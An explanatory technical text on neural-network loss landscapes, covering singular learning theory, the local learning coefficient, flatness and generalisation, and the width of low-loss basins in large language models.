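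The count changes a short way along an axis. At (½, 0) the eigenvalues are ½ and 0, so the effective dimension is close to 1 for small z. The constraint does not appear in the Hessian at the origin because the loss there rises only with the fourth power of the distance.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which uses volume instead of curvature. Its name refers to singular statistical models. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues, and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular because of their symmetries.

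The theory measures how much of parameter space has a loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (without an index, and not an eigenvalue) is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the law to a small ball around one trained network and call the exponent there the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

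Three losses on the unit square, with both weights between 0 and 1, show how the law works:

| Loss | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 | Shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0000008 | 100 |
| w₁² | ½ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0079 | 7 |

The region for w₁² + w₂² is a quarter-circle of radius √ε, with area πε/4. For w₁² it is a strip of width √ε. For w₁²w₂² it is the set of points where w₁w₂ ≤ √ε, and integration gives an area of √ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε). The logarithm comes from the corner where the two axes meet. The exponent ½ correctly corresponds to one condition near the origin, even though the Hessian at the origin has no non-zero eigenvalues.

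In a sum of separate terms, each direction with quadratic growth adds ½ to λ, each with fourth-power growth adds ¼, and each free direction adds nothing. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, and a singular model cannot have more. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore treat 2λ as the local effective dimension in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Unlike MacKay's count, 2λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so specifying a point in the smaller region takes about λ more bits.

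### Where the counts part

The volume law describes the limit of vanishing tolerance, and in that limit any positive curvature counts in full, however small. This separates the LLC sharply from the other counts, as the two made-up networks with 1,000,100 weights show:

| Count | 100 large and a million tiny eigenvalues | All eigenvalues about 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
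| Effective dimension, z = 1 | 101 | 1,009 |
| Effective dimension, z = 0.1 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Effective dimension, z = 0.01 | 1,099 | 92,000 |
| Twice the LLC | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, a step along one of the tiny-curvature directions can reach a length of about 4.5 before the loss leaves the allowed range. Such a direction is therefore effectively free within a ball of radius 1, and it starts to restrict the volume only when the tolerance falls below 0.000005. It still counts as much as a stiff direction in the exact LLC, and only a perfectly flat direction adds nothing.

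Mathematicians can compute the exact LLC for only a few kinds of network. Cullen and colleagues derive it for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. With 14 inputs and 7 outputs, each hidden unit has 21 weights and one rescaling symmetry, so it normally adds 20/2 = 10 to the LLC. A network with 20 hidden units has 420 weights and an LLC of 200. With 100 hidden units it has 2,100 weights, but its LLC is only 367.5, because a quadratic function from 14 inputs to 7 outputs has only 735 coefficients. Widening the network further would add weights without raising the LLC. The formula applies to typical solutions and assumes that any two different quadratic functions of this kind give different outputs somewhere on the data.

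### What the LLC governs in Bayesian learning

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains why statisticians care about this exponent. The free energy of a model is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the prior. For n examples, it is approximately

nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L is the loss of the best weights. The same formula holds for a single region of parameter space, with that region's own L and λ, and the region with the lowest free energy receives the most posterior probability. When the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n.

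Suppose one region has a loss 0.001 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss reduces the region's free energy by 1 and the higher LLC raises it by 69, so the posterior favours the other, simpler region. With a million examples, the reduction is 1,000 and the increase is 138, so the posterior favours the region with the lower loss. The switch happens at about 117,000 examples. If both regions fit equally well, more data only strengthen the preference for the lower LLC.

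### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

For a large network, exact calculation is out of the question. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander near their trained values and recording how far the loss rises. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w\*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch, multiply it by t = n/log n, and move the weights a little way downhill.
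3. In the same step, pull the weights slightly back towards w\* and add Gaussian noise.
4. After many steps, average the loss over the later part of the path, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply the difference by t.

The result approximates λ for the following reason. In the long run, the sampler visits each setting of the weights with probability proportional to exp(−te), where e is the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum. If the volume of weights with loss within e of the minimum grows as c·e^λ, the density of e is proportional to e^(λ−1)·exp(−te), and e has mean λ/t. Multiplying by t gives λ. The constant c drops out, so a very steep quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, just as a gentle one does.

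The pull towards w\* lowers the estimate. If the pull has strength γ and the loss is quadratic, each direction adds ½·λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ/t), where λᵢ is now the curvature of the average loss. The estimate is then half of MacKay's effective dimension with z = γ/t. For the spectrum with a million tiny eigenvalues, it would be about 50 at γ/t = 1 and about 100 at γ/t = 0.1, whereas the true LLC is 500,050.

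Lau and colleagues tested their estimates on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no activation function between them, because the exact learning coefficients of these networks are known. The estimates closely followed the exact values in networks with up to 100 million weights. There is no exact value for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so there they relied only on differences in the estimates between similar networks. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

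### How the estimate can go wrong

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from such a landscape. Most existing guarantees require the gradient to grow no faster than in proportion to the distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show in *From Global to Local* that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this condition. When the gradient grows faster than this, gradient steps can diverge. For example, with the loss w⁴ and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves w from 10 to −30 and then to 1,050.

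Hitchcock and Hoogland also built a stricter test. The earlier one had compared random solutions with the lowest possible LLC, whereas theirs used generated solutions whose individual LLCs they could calculate. Every sampler they tried came close to the true values at some step size, but a significant share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. SGLD also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, worked over a wider range of step sizes. On a small transformer, this variant failed visibly when the steps were too large, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

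Even a stable run has a bias that depends on the step size, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also notes. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates this bias for the loss u², where the correct answer is 0.5. A moderate step size gives 0.526, and doubling it gives 0.556. For u²v², the error comes instead from the logarithm in the volume law, whose effect shrinks so slowly that even a perfect sampler would return about 0.43 at t = 10,000.

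Larger errors come from the baseline loss that is subtracted. At t = 10,000, an error of 0.001 in this baseline shifts the estimate by 10. When Cai used the lowest noisy loss on the path as the baseline, the estimate for u² was 11.

The baseline problem is worse partway through training because the sampler can move to lower loss. In five small classifiers of handwritten digits, the usual estimate averaged −3,161 after one pass through the data, although an LLC cannot be negative. It rose to 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. Cai proposes an estimate based on the variance of the loss, which needs no baseline, and subtracts the part of the variance that comes from using small batches. For the same networks, this estimate was 1,385, 180 and 228. The two estimates moved in opposite directions early in training. Neither isolates the LLC at that stage, since a slope in the loss lowers the usual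 estimate and raises the variance.

The LLC also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the LLC, because a neighbourhood's LLC is the lowest LLC of any solution inside it. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small ball around (0, ½) has an LLC of ½. Once the radius exceeds ½, the ball includes solutions with w₂ = 0, and the LLC drops to ¼.

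### A test in a billion-parameter language model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined how far the estimator's samples move in a real language model. They used Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 fully connected blocks, and measured each of the 144 components separately at 154 points in training. The model's task was to complete sequences of nested brackets. Their loss was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's original predictions, so the original weights were an exact minimum.

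Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the prior and carried no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore drew weights from a Gaussian and kept only the draws that preserved the predictions. Among other limits, the divergence could be at most 0.02 nats and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points.

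Inside that region, when the random changes were about 2.5 per cent of a typical weight, the average loss matched the quadratic approximation from the Fisher information to within 0.04 per cent. The LLC estimate was therefore half of MacKay's effective dimension, and the researchers could compute it from the Fisher spectrum without sampling. At one intermediate setting, terms beyond the quadratic changed the count by about 0.03 per cent.

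The count never settled at a fixed value. With large z, the estimate is proportional to the trace of the Fisher matrix. As z fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the count grew roughly as z^(−0.6), or about fourfold for each tenfold reduction. This growth implies that each tenfold range of curvature contains about four times as many directions as the range above it. That ratio is between the values of one and ten implied by the two spectral laws from image classifiers. Again, the spectrum has no gap that would fix the number of determined directions.

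When samples left the region, the SGLD estimates followed the fourth-order growth of the loss across training, with a correlation of 0.50 after adjusting for curvature and other trends. The corresponding correlation with the Fisher trace was near zero (−0.07). Earlier LLC curves for large models may therefore reflect how the loss behaves far from the trained weights, where the model makes different predictions.

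This does not refute the volume law. Ji and colleagues prove that the LLC is exactly half the rank of the Jacobian wherever that rank is constant nearby. The theory gives information beyond the Fisher matrix only where the rank drops, as it does at the origin for w₁²w₂². They found no sign of such a point near the trained weights, but they tested only one model on one artificial task and changed one component at a time.

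### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

The LLC measures how fast a volume shrinks, but not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate its size. They choose a random direction, find the distance r along it at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount, and repeat this for many directions. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. Weighting each point by its density under the distribution of initial weights turns the volume into a probability.

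The loss volume contains nearby weights with low loss on labelled data. The KL volume contains nearby weights whose predictions stay close to the original network's, whether or not those predictions are correct. The KL volume is stricter because networks with the same loss can make different predictions.

For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance of drawing weights within 0.01 nats of the trained model is one in 10^360,000,000, or nearly twelve factors of ten per weight. The chance is this low both because the neighbourhood is small and because the trained weights lie far from typical initial ones. The estimate excludes equally good language models that make quite different predictions. It also excludes copies with rearranged hidden units, but these hardly matter on this scale, since a layer of 1,000 units has only about 10^2,568 arrangements.

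The true probability is likely much higher, because the method tends to miss the long, flat directions that make up most of the volume. On the made-up spectrum, almost every random direction has a curvature close to the average, 0.001, but the volume depends on the geometric mean of the curvatures, which is almost exactly 0.00001. Typical radii are therefore about ten times too short. The volume calculation raises that error to the power of a million, so the estimated volume is too small by a million orders of magnitude. Averaging over all possible directions would give the correct volume, but extremely rare directions dominate that average.

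Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven choice. A large overestimate is very unlikely, so they can treat whichever version of the method gives the largest volume as the most accurate. In a network with 4,810 weights, using only the diagonal of the Hessian to choose directions helped a great deal, but using the full Hessian hardly helped. They suggest that the directions that are flattest at the trained weights may differ slightly from those in which the neighbourhood extends furthest, which would fit the curved valleys described earlier.

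In Pythia-31M, the estimated volume grew with the allowed divergence ε roughly as ε^(n/2), the rate for a regular model with no free directions. This is only weak evidence against flat directions, because nearly every random line has a component along some stiff direction. The divergence therefore grows as the square of the distance r along the line, which makes rⁿ proportional to ε^(n/2) even if most directions are flat. Comparisons between networks are more informative. An image classifier that researchers trained to do badly on held-out examples had a smaller volume than a normal one, although both fitted their training data.

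### Volume and gradient descent

If gradient descent sampled from the Bayesian posterior, large volumes would explain what training finds. Scherlis and Belrose think it probably does not do so in real networks, and a quadratic loss shows why. Suppose the initial weights have variance 1 in every direction. After one unit of training time, gradient descent reduces the variance to about 0.000000002 along a direction with curvature 10, but only to 0.82 along one with curvature 0.1. The Bayesian posterior would have variances of 0.09 and 0.91. Gradient descent reduces the variance far too much in the high-curvature direction, and the noise from small batches does not correct this because it is stronger in such directions. A weaker claim may still be true, that volume affects which basin training reaches but not the position within it.

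In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence for some such link. For several small two-class tasks, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each pattern of test labels appeared. These frequencies correlated closely with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, even though the posterior probabilities of different patterns varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The choice of optimiser and batch size caused smaller differences. However, they compared the probabilities of label patterns, not of individual regions of weight space, and their posterior estimate relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

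Levine still lists the connection between singular learning theory and gradient descent as an open problem. Grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later, shows that volume cannot be the whole explanation. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a move from a basin with a high LLC to one with a lower LLC. The second basin has the higher posterior probability throughout, since the data never change, but the network can stay in the first for a long time. In their account, the LLC ranks the two basins, while training dynamics determine when the network moves.

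## Rescaled weights and the dispute over flatness and generalisation

A network generalises if it predicts well on inputs outside its training data. Since the 1990s, many researchers have argued that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, and some have built training methods on this idea. The main objection is that rescaling the weights can make a minimum sharper without changing any predictions.

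### From flat minima to fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued in *Flat Minima* that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because many of its weights need only a rough value. They reasoned that a network with a short description is simple, and that simple networks overfit less.

One way to count the bits needed to describe trained weights is to draw a box around them, with sides parallel to the axes, inside which the outputs stay almost the same. Each weight is then described by repeatedly halving the range it could take, writing one bit each time, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. Making a side ten times as long saves about 3.3 bits.

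A standard theorem of learning theory supports the last step. If a code chosen before the data are seen describes the trained network in b bits, then with 95 per cent probability the network's error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on the n training examples by at most √((0.69b + 3)/(2n)). For 50,000 examples, this limit is about 8 percentage points at 1,000 bits and 26 at 10,000. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a network with a long description may still generalise well.

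Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also designed a training method that searches for large boxes, and tested it on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27 per cent error. Ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten trained in the ordinary way exceeded it by 1.10 to 1.37 points. But the method also left only one hidden unit active, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flatness from that of a smaller network.

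### The same function at a sharper minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the objection about rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. The two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x illustrates it. Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the model fits its training example perfectly, and the Hessian has eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0.

| Weights | Output | Top eigenvalue | Other eigenvalue | Loss after the worst step of 0.1 (second order) |
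|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (2, ½) | x | 4.25 | 0 | 0.021 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three settings compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. At (10, 0.1), reducing w₂ by 0.1 sets it to zero, and the model then outputs 0 for every input.

Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can raise the top eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum above any chosen value, provided that the Hessian there is not zero. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. The number of positive eigenvalues it may leave small is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer. In Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 classifier, that is the last layer, with 1,280 weights. At an exact minimum of such a network, rescaling could therefore make all but at most 1,280 of the positive eigenvalues arbitrarily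 large.

Measuring flatness by volume fails for a different reason. Dinh and colleagues show that in a network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, which makes all minima equally flat. In the two-weight model, the valley narrows as w₁ grows but never ends, and its area from w₁ = 10 to 100 is the same as from 1 to 10.

The original argument is weakest in its first step. The number of bits used to describe a weight depends on both the precision it needs and the range of values it could have taken. If rescaling stretches both by the same factor, the number of bits stays the same. Flatness reflects only the precision, so it is a proxy for description length only when the range is fixed.

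### What rescaling cannot change

Rescaling replaces the Hessian H with DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors. Since D is invertible, DHDv = 0 exactly when H(Dv) = 0, so the number of independent, exactly flat directions stays the same. At a minimum, this also holds for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Away from a minimum, a nonlinear change of coordinates adds a term that depends on the gradient, which can create or remove flat directions.

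Rescaling can, however, change counts that use a threshold. Two copies of the two-weight model, placed side by side with separate weights and outputs, have eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0 when every weight is 1. Rescaling the first pair of weights to (100, 0.01) leaves the function unchanged but changes the eigenvalues to about 10,000, 2, 0 and 0. If a direction counts as flat when its curvature is below a thousandth of the largest, the number of flat directions rises from two to three. The effective dimension (the count of directions that the data determine) also rises, from 1.33 to 1.67 at z = 1.

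The number of exactly flat directions is thus a sounder measure, but it can be useless for predicting test error. In the earlier example of a straight line with one training point, the constant function 1 and the line 3x both fit perfectly. With squared error, the Hessian of a model that is linear in its weights is the same at every setting of the weights, so any measure computed from it gives these two functions the same score, even though they predict differently on new inputs.

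### Measures that correct for scale

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the two-weight model, this means multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights involved. The result is a matrix of ones at every perfect fit, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) count as equally sharp.

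This correction handles the rescaling of individual weights, but not the symmetries of attention in transformers. Those symmetries mix several weights together, so they can change the adaptive sharpness. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites arguments that a meaningful measure for transformers must first remove all such symmetries.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, does this by treating all equivalent settings as a single point and taking the trace of the Hessian on the smaller space that results. For networks that fit their data perfectly under squared error, a chain of theorems then leads from training to test error:

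1. Suppose that small deviations from the minimum do not grow, on average, at the next step of gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η. Then the trace is at most 2B/η, or 100 for a batch of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1.
2. A small trace limits how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the training inputs.
3. If new inputs mostly lie close to training inputs, this limits the error on them.

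Some dependence on scale remains, because the trace depends on how one measures distance in the smaller space, and the limit in the second step includes the size of the first layer's weights, which depends on which equivalent setting one picks to represent the point. In an experiment with a ten-unit network, all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied the first limit, but this tests only the first step of the argument.

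Another way is to measure distance by how much the predictions change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix for this and proves that the result does not depend on the parameterisation. Such a measure can lose too much information, however. At a perfect fit the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix, so every direction that isn't flat has a curvature of exactly 1 relative to that matrix. More generally, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out that a good measure must be unaffected by rescaling, but that this does not guarantee that it predicts test error.

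Maddox and colleagues take a simpler approach and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. Strictly, this does not answer the objection, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are settings of the same model, but it works in practice if training rarely produces such lopsided settings. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts at (0.1, 0.2) ends near (1, 1), with a top eigenvalue of 2.0002, but one that starts at (5, 0) ends with a top eigenvalue of about 25. Comparisons within one parameterisation are thus safer when all the networks started from weights of similar, balanced size.

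### Whether the flattest solutions generalise

Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the two-weight model, w₁² + w₂² is never below 2 when w₁w₂ = 1. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) use this lower limit to defend a narrower claim about the flattest networks that fit the data perfectly. They study two-layer networks with Gaussian noise as input and labels that depend on only a few input directions.

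Such a network can fit its training data even if its first layer points in the wrong directions, but it predicts badly on new data. Vardhan and colleagues prove that, with ReLU units and n training examples, rescaling cannot bring the Hessian trace of these bad solutions below about √n times the lowest possible value. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that all solutions close to the flattest generalise if the labels contain little noise and the network can represent the true function closely enough.

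Whether flat solutions generalise depends on the data. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that flatness implies generalisation for some two-layer ReLU networks, but found that for others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Training methods that minimise sharpness also failed in some of these cases. In others, the same methods found solutions that generalised, so flatness alone cannot explain their success. Vardhan and colleagues reply that the counterexample relies on inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and that its key condition almost never holds for Gaussian inputs. Real images and text follow neither distribution, so neither result settles what happens in practice.

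### Effective dimension and double descent

As networks get wider, their test error often falls, rises and then falls again. This pattern, known as double descent, is puzzling if one measures complexity by the number of weights. Maddox and colleagues reproduced it with ResNet-18 networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Among the networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimension, which they computed from the training data alone, rose and fell with the test loss. Their explanation is that a network barely large enough to fit the data depends on precise weight values, while a wider one can fit the data in more ways, and training can reach a solution that depends on fewer directions in weight space.

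They compared several measures by their correlation with test performance:

| Measure | Test loss, varying width | Test error, varying width | Test loss, varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity to random noise | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Same, with noise scaled to each weight | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

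Sensitivity to random noise, another measure of flatness, made larger networks look sharper even when they generalised better, because noise of a given size per weight makes a longer step in a larger network. The path-norm combines the sizes of the weights along every path through the network and does not use curvature. It did about as well as effective dimension once Maddox and colleagues took its logarithm. Curvature may therefore not explain double descent.

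Networks of different widths also have different parameter spaces, so this comparison only loosely follows the paper's rule of keeping the parameterisation fixed. The ResNet estimate used only the 100 largest eigenvalues, each of which adds less than 1, so it could never exceed 100. It reflects the size of the leading curvatures and gives little information about the number of flat directions.

### Does flatness predict test error?

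In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed predictors of generalisation, and sharpness measures performed best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). But most networks in such studies were small image classifiers.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues repeated the test with larger models and adaptive sharpness. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper network of every pair has the higher test error, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 22 and 37 per cent, the correlation was close to zero or negative. They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions did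 consistently worse on sketches and other unusual images. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although some copies performed very differently on harder test questions.

To check whether large datasets or imperfect fits were to blame, they trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), sharper networks tended to have higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

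Their explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. High learning rates lead to flatter minima, and they often help when a network starts from random weights. But in fine-tuning, they can damage useful features the model already has, so the flatter networks do worse on unfamiliar data.

Choosing the right measure of sharpness also requires knowing something about the solution, such as how many inputs matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, like several two-weight models combined. With a suitable correction for scale, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) therefore have an average sharpness of 1 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, while (½, ½, ½, ½) have 2 and ½, so the two measures disagree about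 which set is flatter. The average is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst case is better if all of them do.

More recent results are also mixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared minima on the same small dataset and found that those reached by training on more data looked sharp on that dataset, yet generalised better than the flat minima reached by training on it alone. The paper's explanation is that the better minima occupy too little volume for training to find them without the extra data. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes an experiment on grokking, the delayed generalisation discussed earlier, in which steering networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably. Because that experiment changed flatness deliberately, it is better evidence than a correlation that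 flatness plays a causal role, though only for tasks on which networks grok.

In *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (September 2026), Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta removed rescaling from the question. A "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a "student" with the same architecture learns to match it. The second layer is fixed and each hidden unit reads its own part of the input, so no symmetry can change the curvature without changing the function. They calculated the Hessian spectrum and test error as the number of examples grew, and simulations agreed closely with the theory.

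When the student learned numerical outputs, average curvature and the largest curvature both fell along with the test error. When it learned two classes, this happened only when there were far fewer examples than weights. With more examples the relation disappeared, and with more still it sometimes reversed, so that flatter minima had higher test error. Rescaling therefore cannot be the only reason flatness fails to predict test error. This evidence is limited because each amount of data produces a different loss landscape, whereas the usual claim compares minima within the same one.

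Among networks with the same architecture, training data and type of training, flatness corrected for scale can still indicate which will generalise better, as it did within groups of ResNets on CIFAR-10. In some simple models, the flattest solutions provably generalise. Neither finding implies that sharp minima generalise badly, or that a network with more flat directions will do better on new data. Held-out data are far more reliable for choosing between trained networks. A test set of 10,000 examples is enough to estimate an error rate of 20 per cent to within about 0.8 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

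## How far the flat region extends in large models

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to the trained weights. Fine-tuning, compression and added noise move the weights a finite distance, over which the curvature and the flat directions can change. To find out how far a low-loss region extends, researchers have to move the weights and test the network again.

### Paths between separately trained networks

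In 2018, Timur Garipov, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues looked for low-loss paths between image classifiers trained from different random initial weights. The loss rose steeply along the straight line between two such networks, but it hardly rose along a path with a single bend, once they had trained the position of the bend to keep the loss low. Researchers call the existence of such low-loss paths mode connectivity.

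In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x, a path with one bend can connect two solutions while keeping the loss low. The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit perfectly, but on the straight line between them the loss reaches 0.158 at the midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). If the path bends at (1, 1), the loss never exceeds 0.008.

Separately trained networks can therefore lie in the same connected region of low loss. However, such a path is one carefully chosen curve, so finding it gives little information about how wide the region is. Predictions can also change along the path even where the loss does not.

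### Basins in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the width of the flat region by moving the weights of chat models in random directions and rerunning standard tests. Each move added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics (GSM8K), programming and the refusal of harmful requests.

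For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to σ = 0.001, and the mathematics and general-knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to σ = 0.0015. The programming score held up at first and then collapsed:

| Noise per weight (σ) | Length of the whole step | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
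| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the region of stable scores a basin. Its width varied with the skill and the model. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. Across six Qwen2.5 models, larger models had wider basins. The model with 0.5 billion weights had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

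The flat floor comes partly from tests that mark each answer as either right or wrong, so a model can become less sure of an answer without scoring lower. When Chen and colleagues scored the same model by the probability it gave to text, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor. Weight changes within this kind of basin preserve the model's skills but only loosely preserve its predictions. For example, noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B all refused a request for help with hacking a government database, but they worded their refusals differently, even though each copy always chose its most likely next token.

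The basin's exact size is less certain than its shape. In one test, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score completely unchanged at σ = 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, in which the score stayed constant only up to 0.001. The paper also gives the noise level used in its fine-tuning guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.

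Random steps also fail to reveal the steepest directions, because the rise in loss along a random direction depends on roughly the average curvature. When the researchers used gradients to search for the most damaging step of a given length, every score for all three models was already at its worst at the smallest length they tried. Each basin therefore has a few directions in which even a short step leaves it.

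### What basin size says about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset, and can damage skills the model already had. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on this damage from the size of the basin. Let g(w) be the average score of a model after Gaussian noise of size σ has disturbed its weights w. Fine-tuning moves the centre of this cloud of noisy models by some distance r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so their average scores cannot differ much, however erratically the score depends on the weights. For scores between 0 and 1, this gives

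g(after) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(before)) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If the average score is 0.9 at σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.83 after the weights move by 0.001, 0.61 after a move of 0.003, and only 0.02 after a move of 0.01. Fine-tuning moves the weights much further. One pass over Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. Even a short run on harmful requests moved it by 0.071, where the guaranteed score is practically zero. With σ = 0.03 and the same average score, the guaranteed score after that move would be 0.14.

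The guarantee is weak because it covers every direction, including the worst. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 251, but its component along any one fixed direction is typically only about 0.003. A model can therefore tolerate random steps of length 251, while the theorem's guarantee for steps in a chosen direction extends only a few thousandths. The guarantee also applies only to a model that adds fresh noise to its weights before answering, not to the fine-tuned model itself.

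In practice, the direction of fine-tuning matters more than whether the weights stay within the radius of the random basin. Along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version, which is 152 away, safety held up about as well as along a random direction. It fell sooner along the Alpaca direction, and it collapsed quickly along the direction learned from harmful requests, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming remained intact. In another comparison, the safety basin was much narrower along the direction produced by training the model to write insecure code than along the one produced by training it to write secure code, although general knowledge was equally stable along both.

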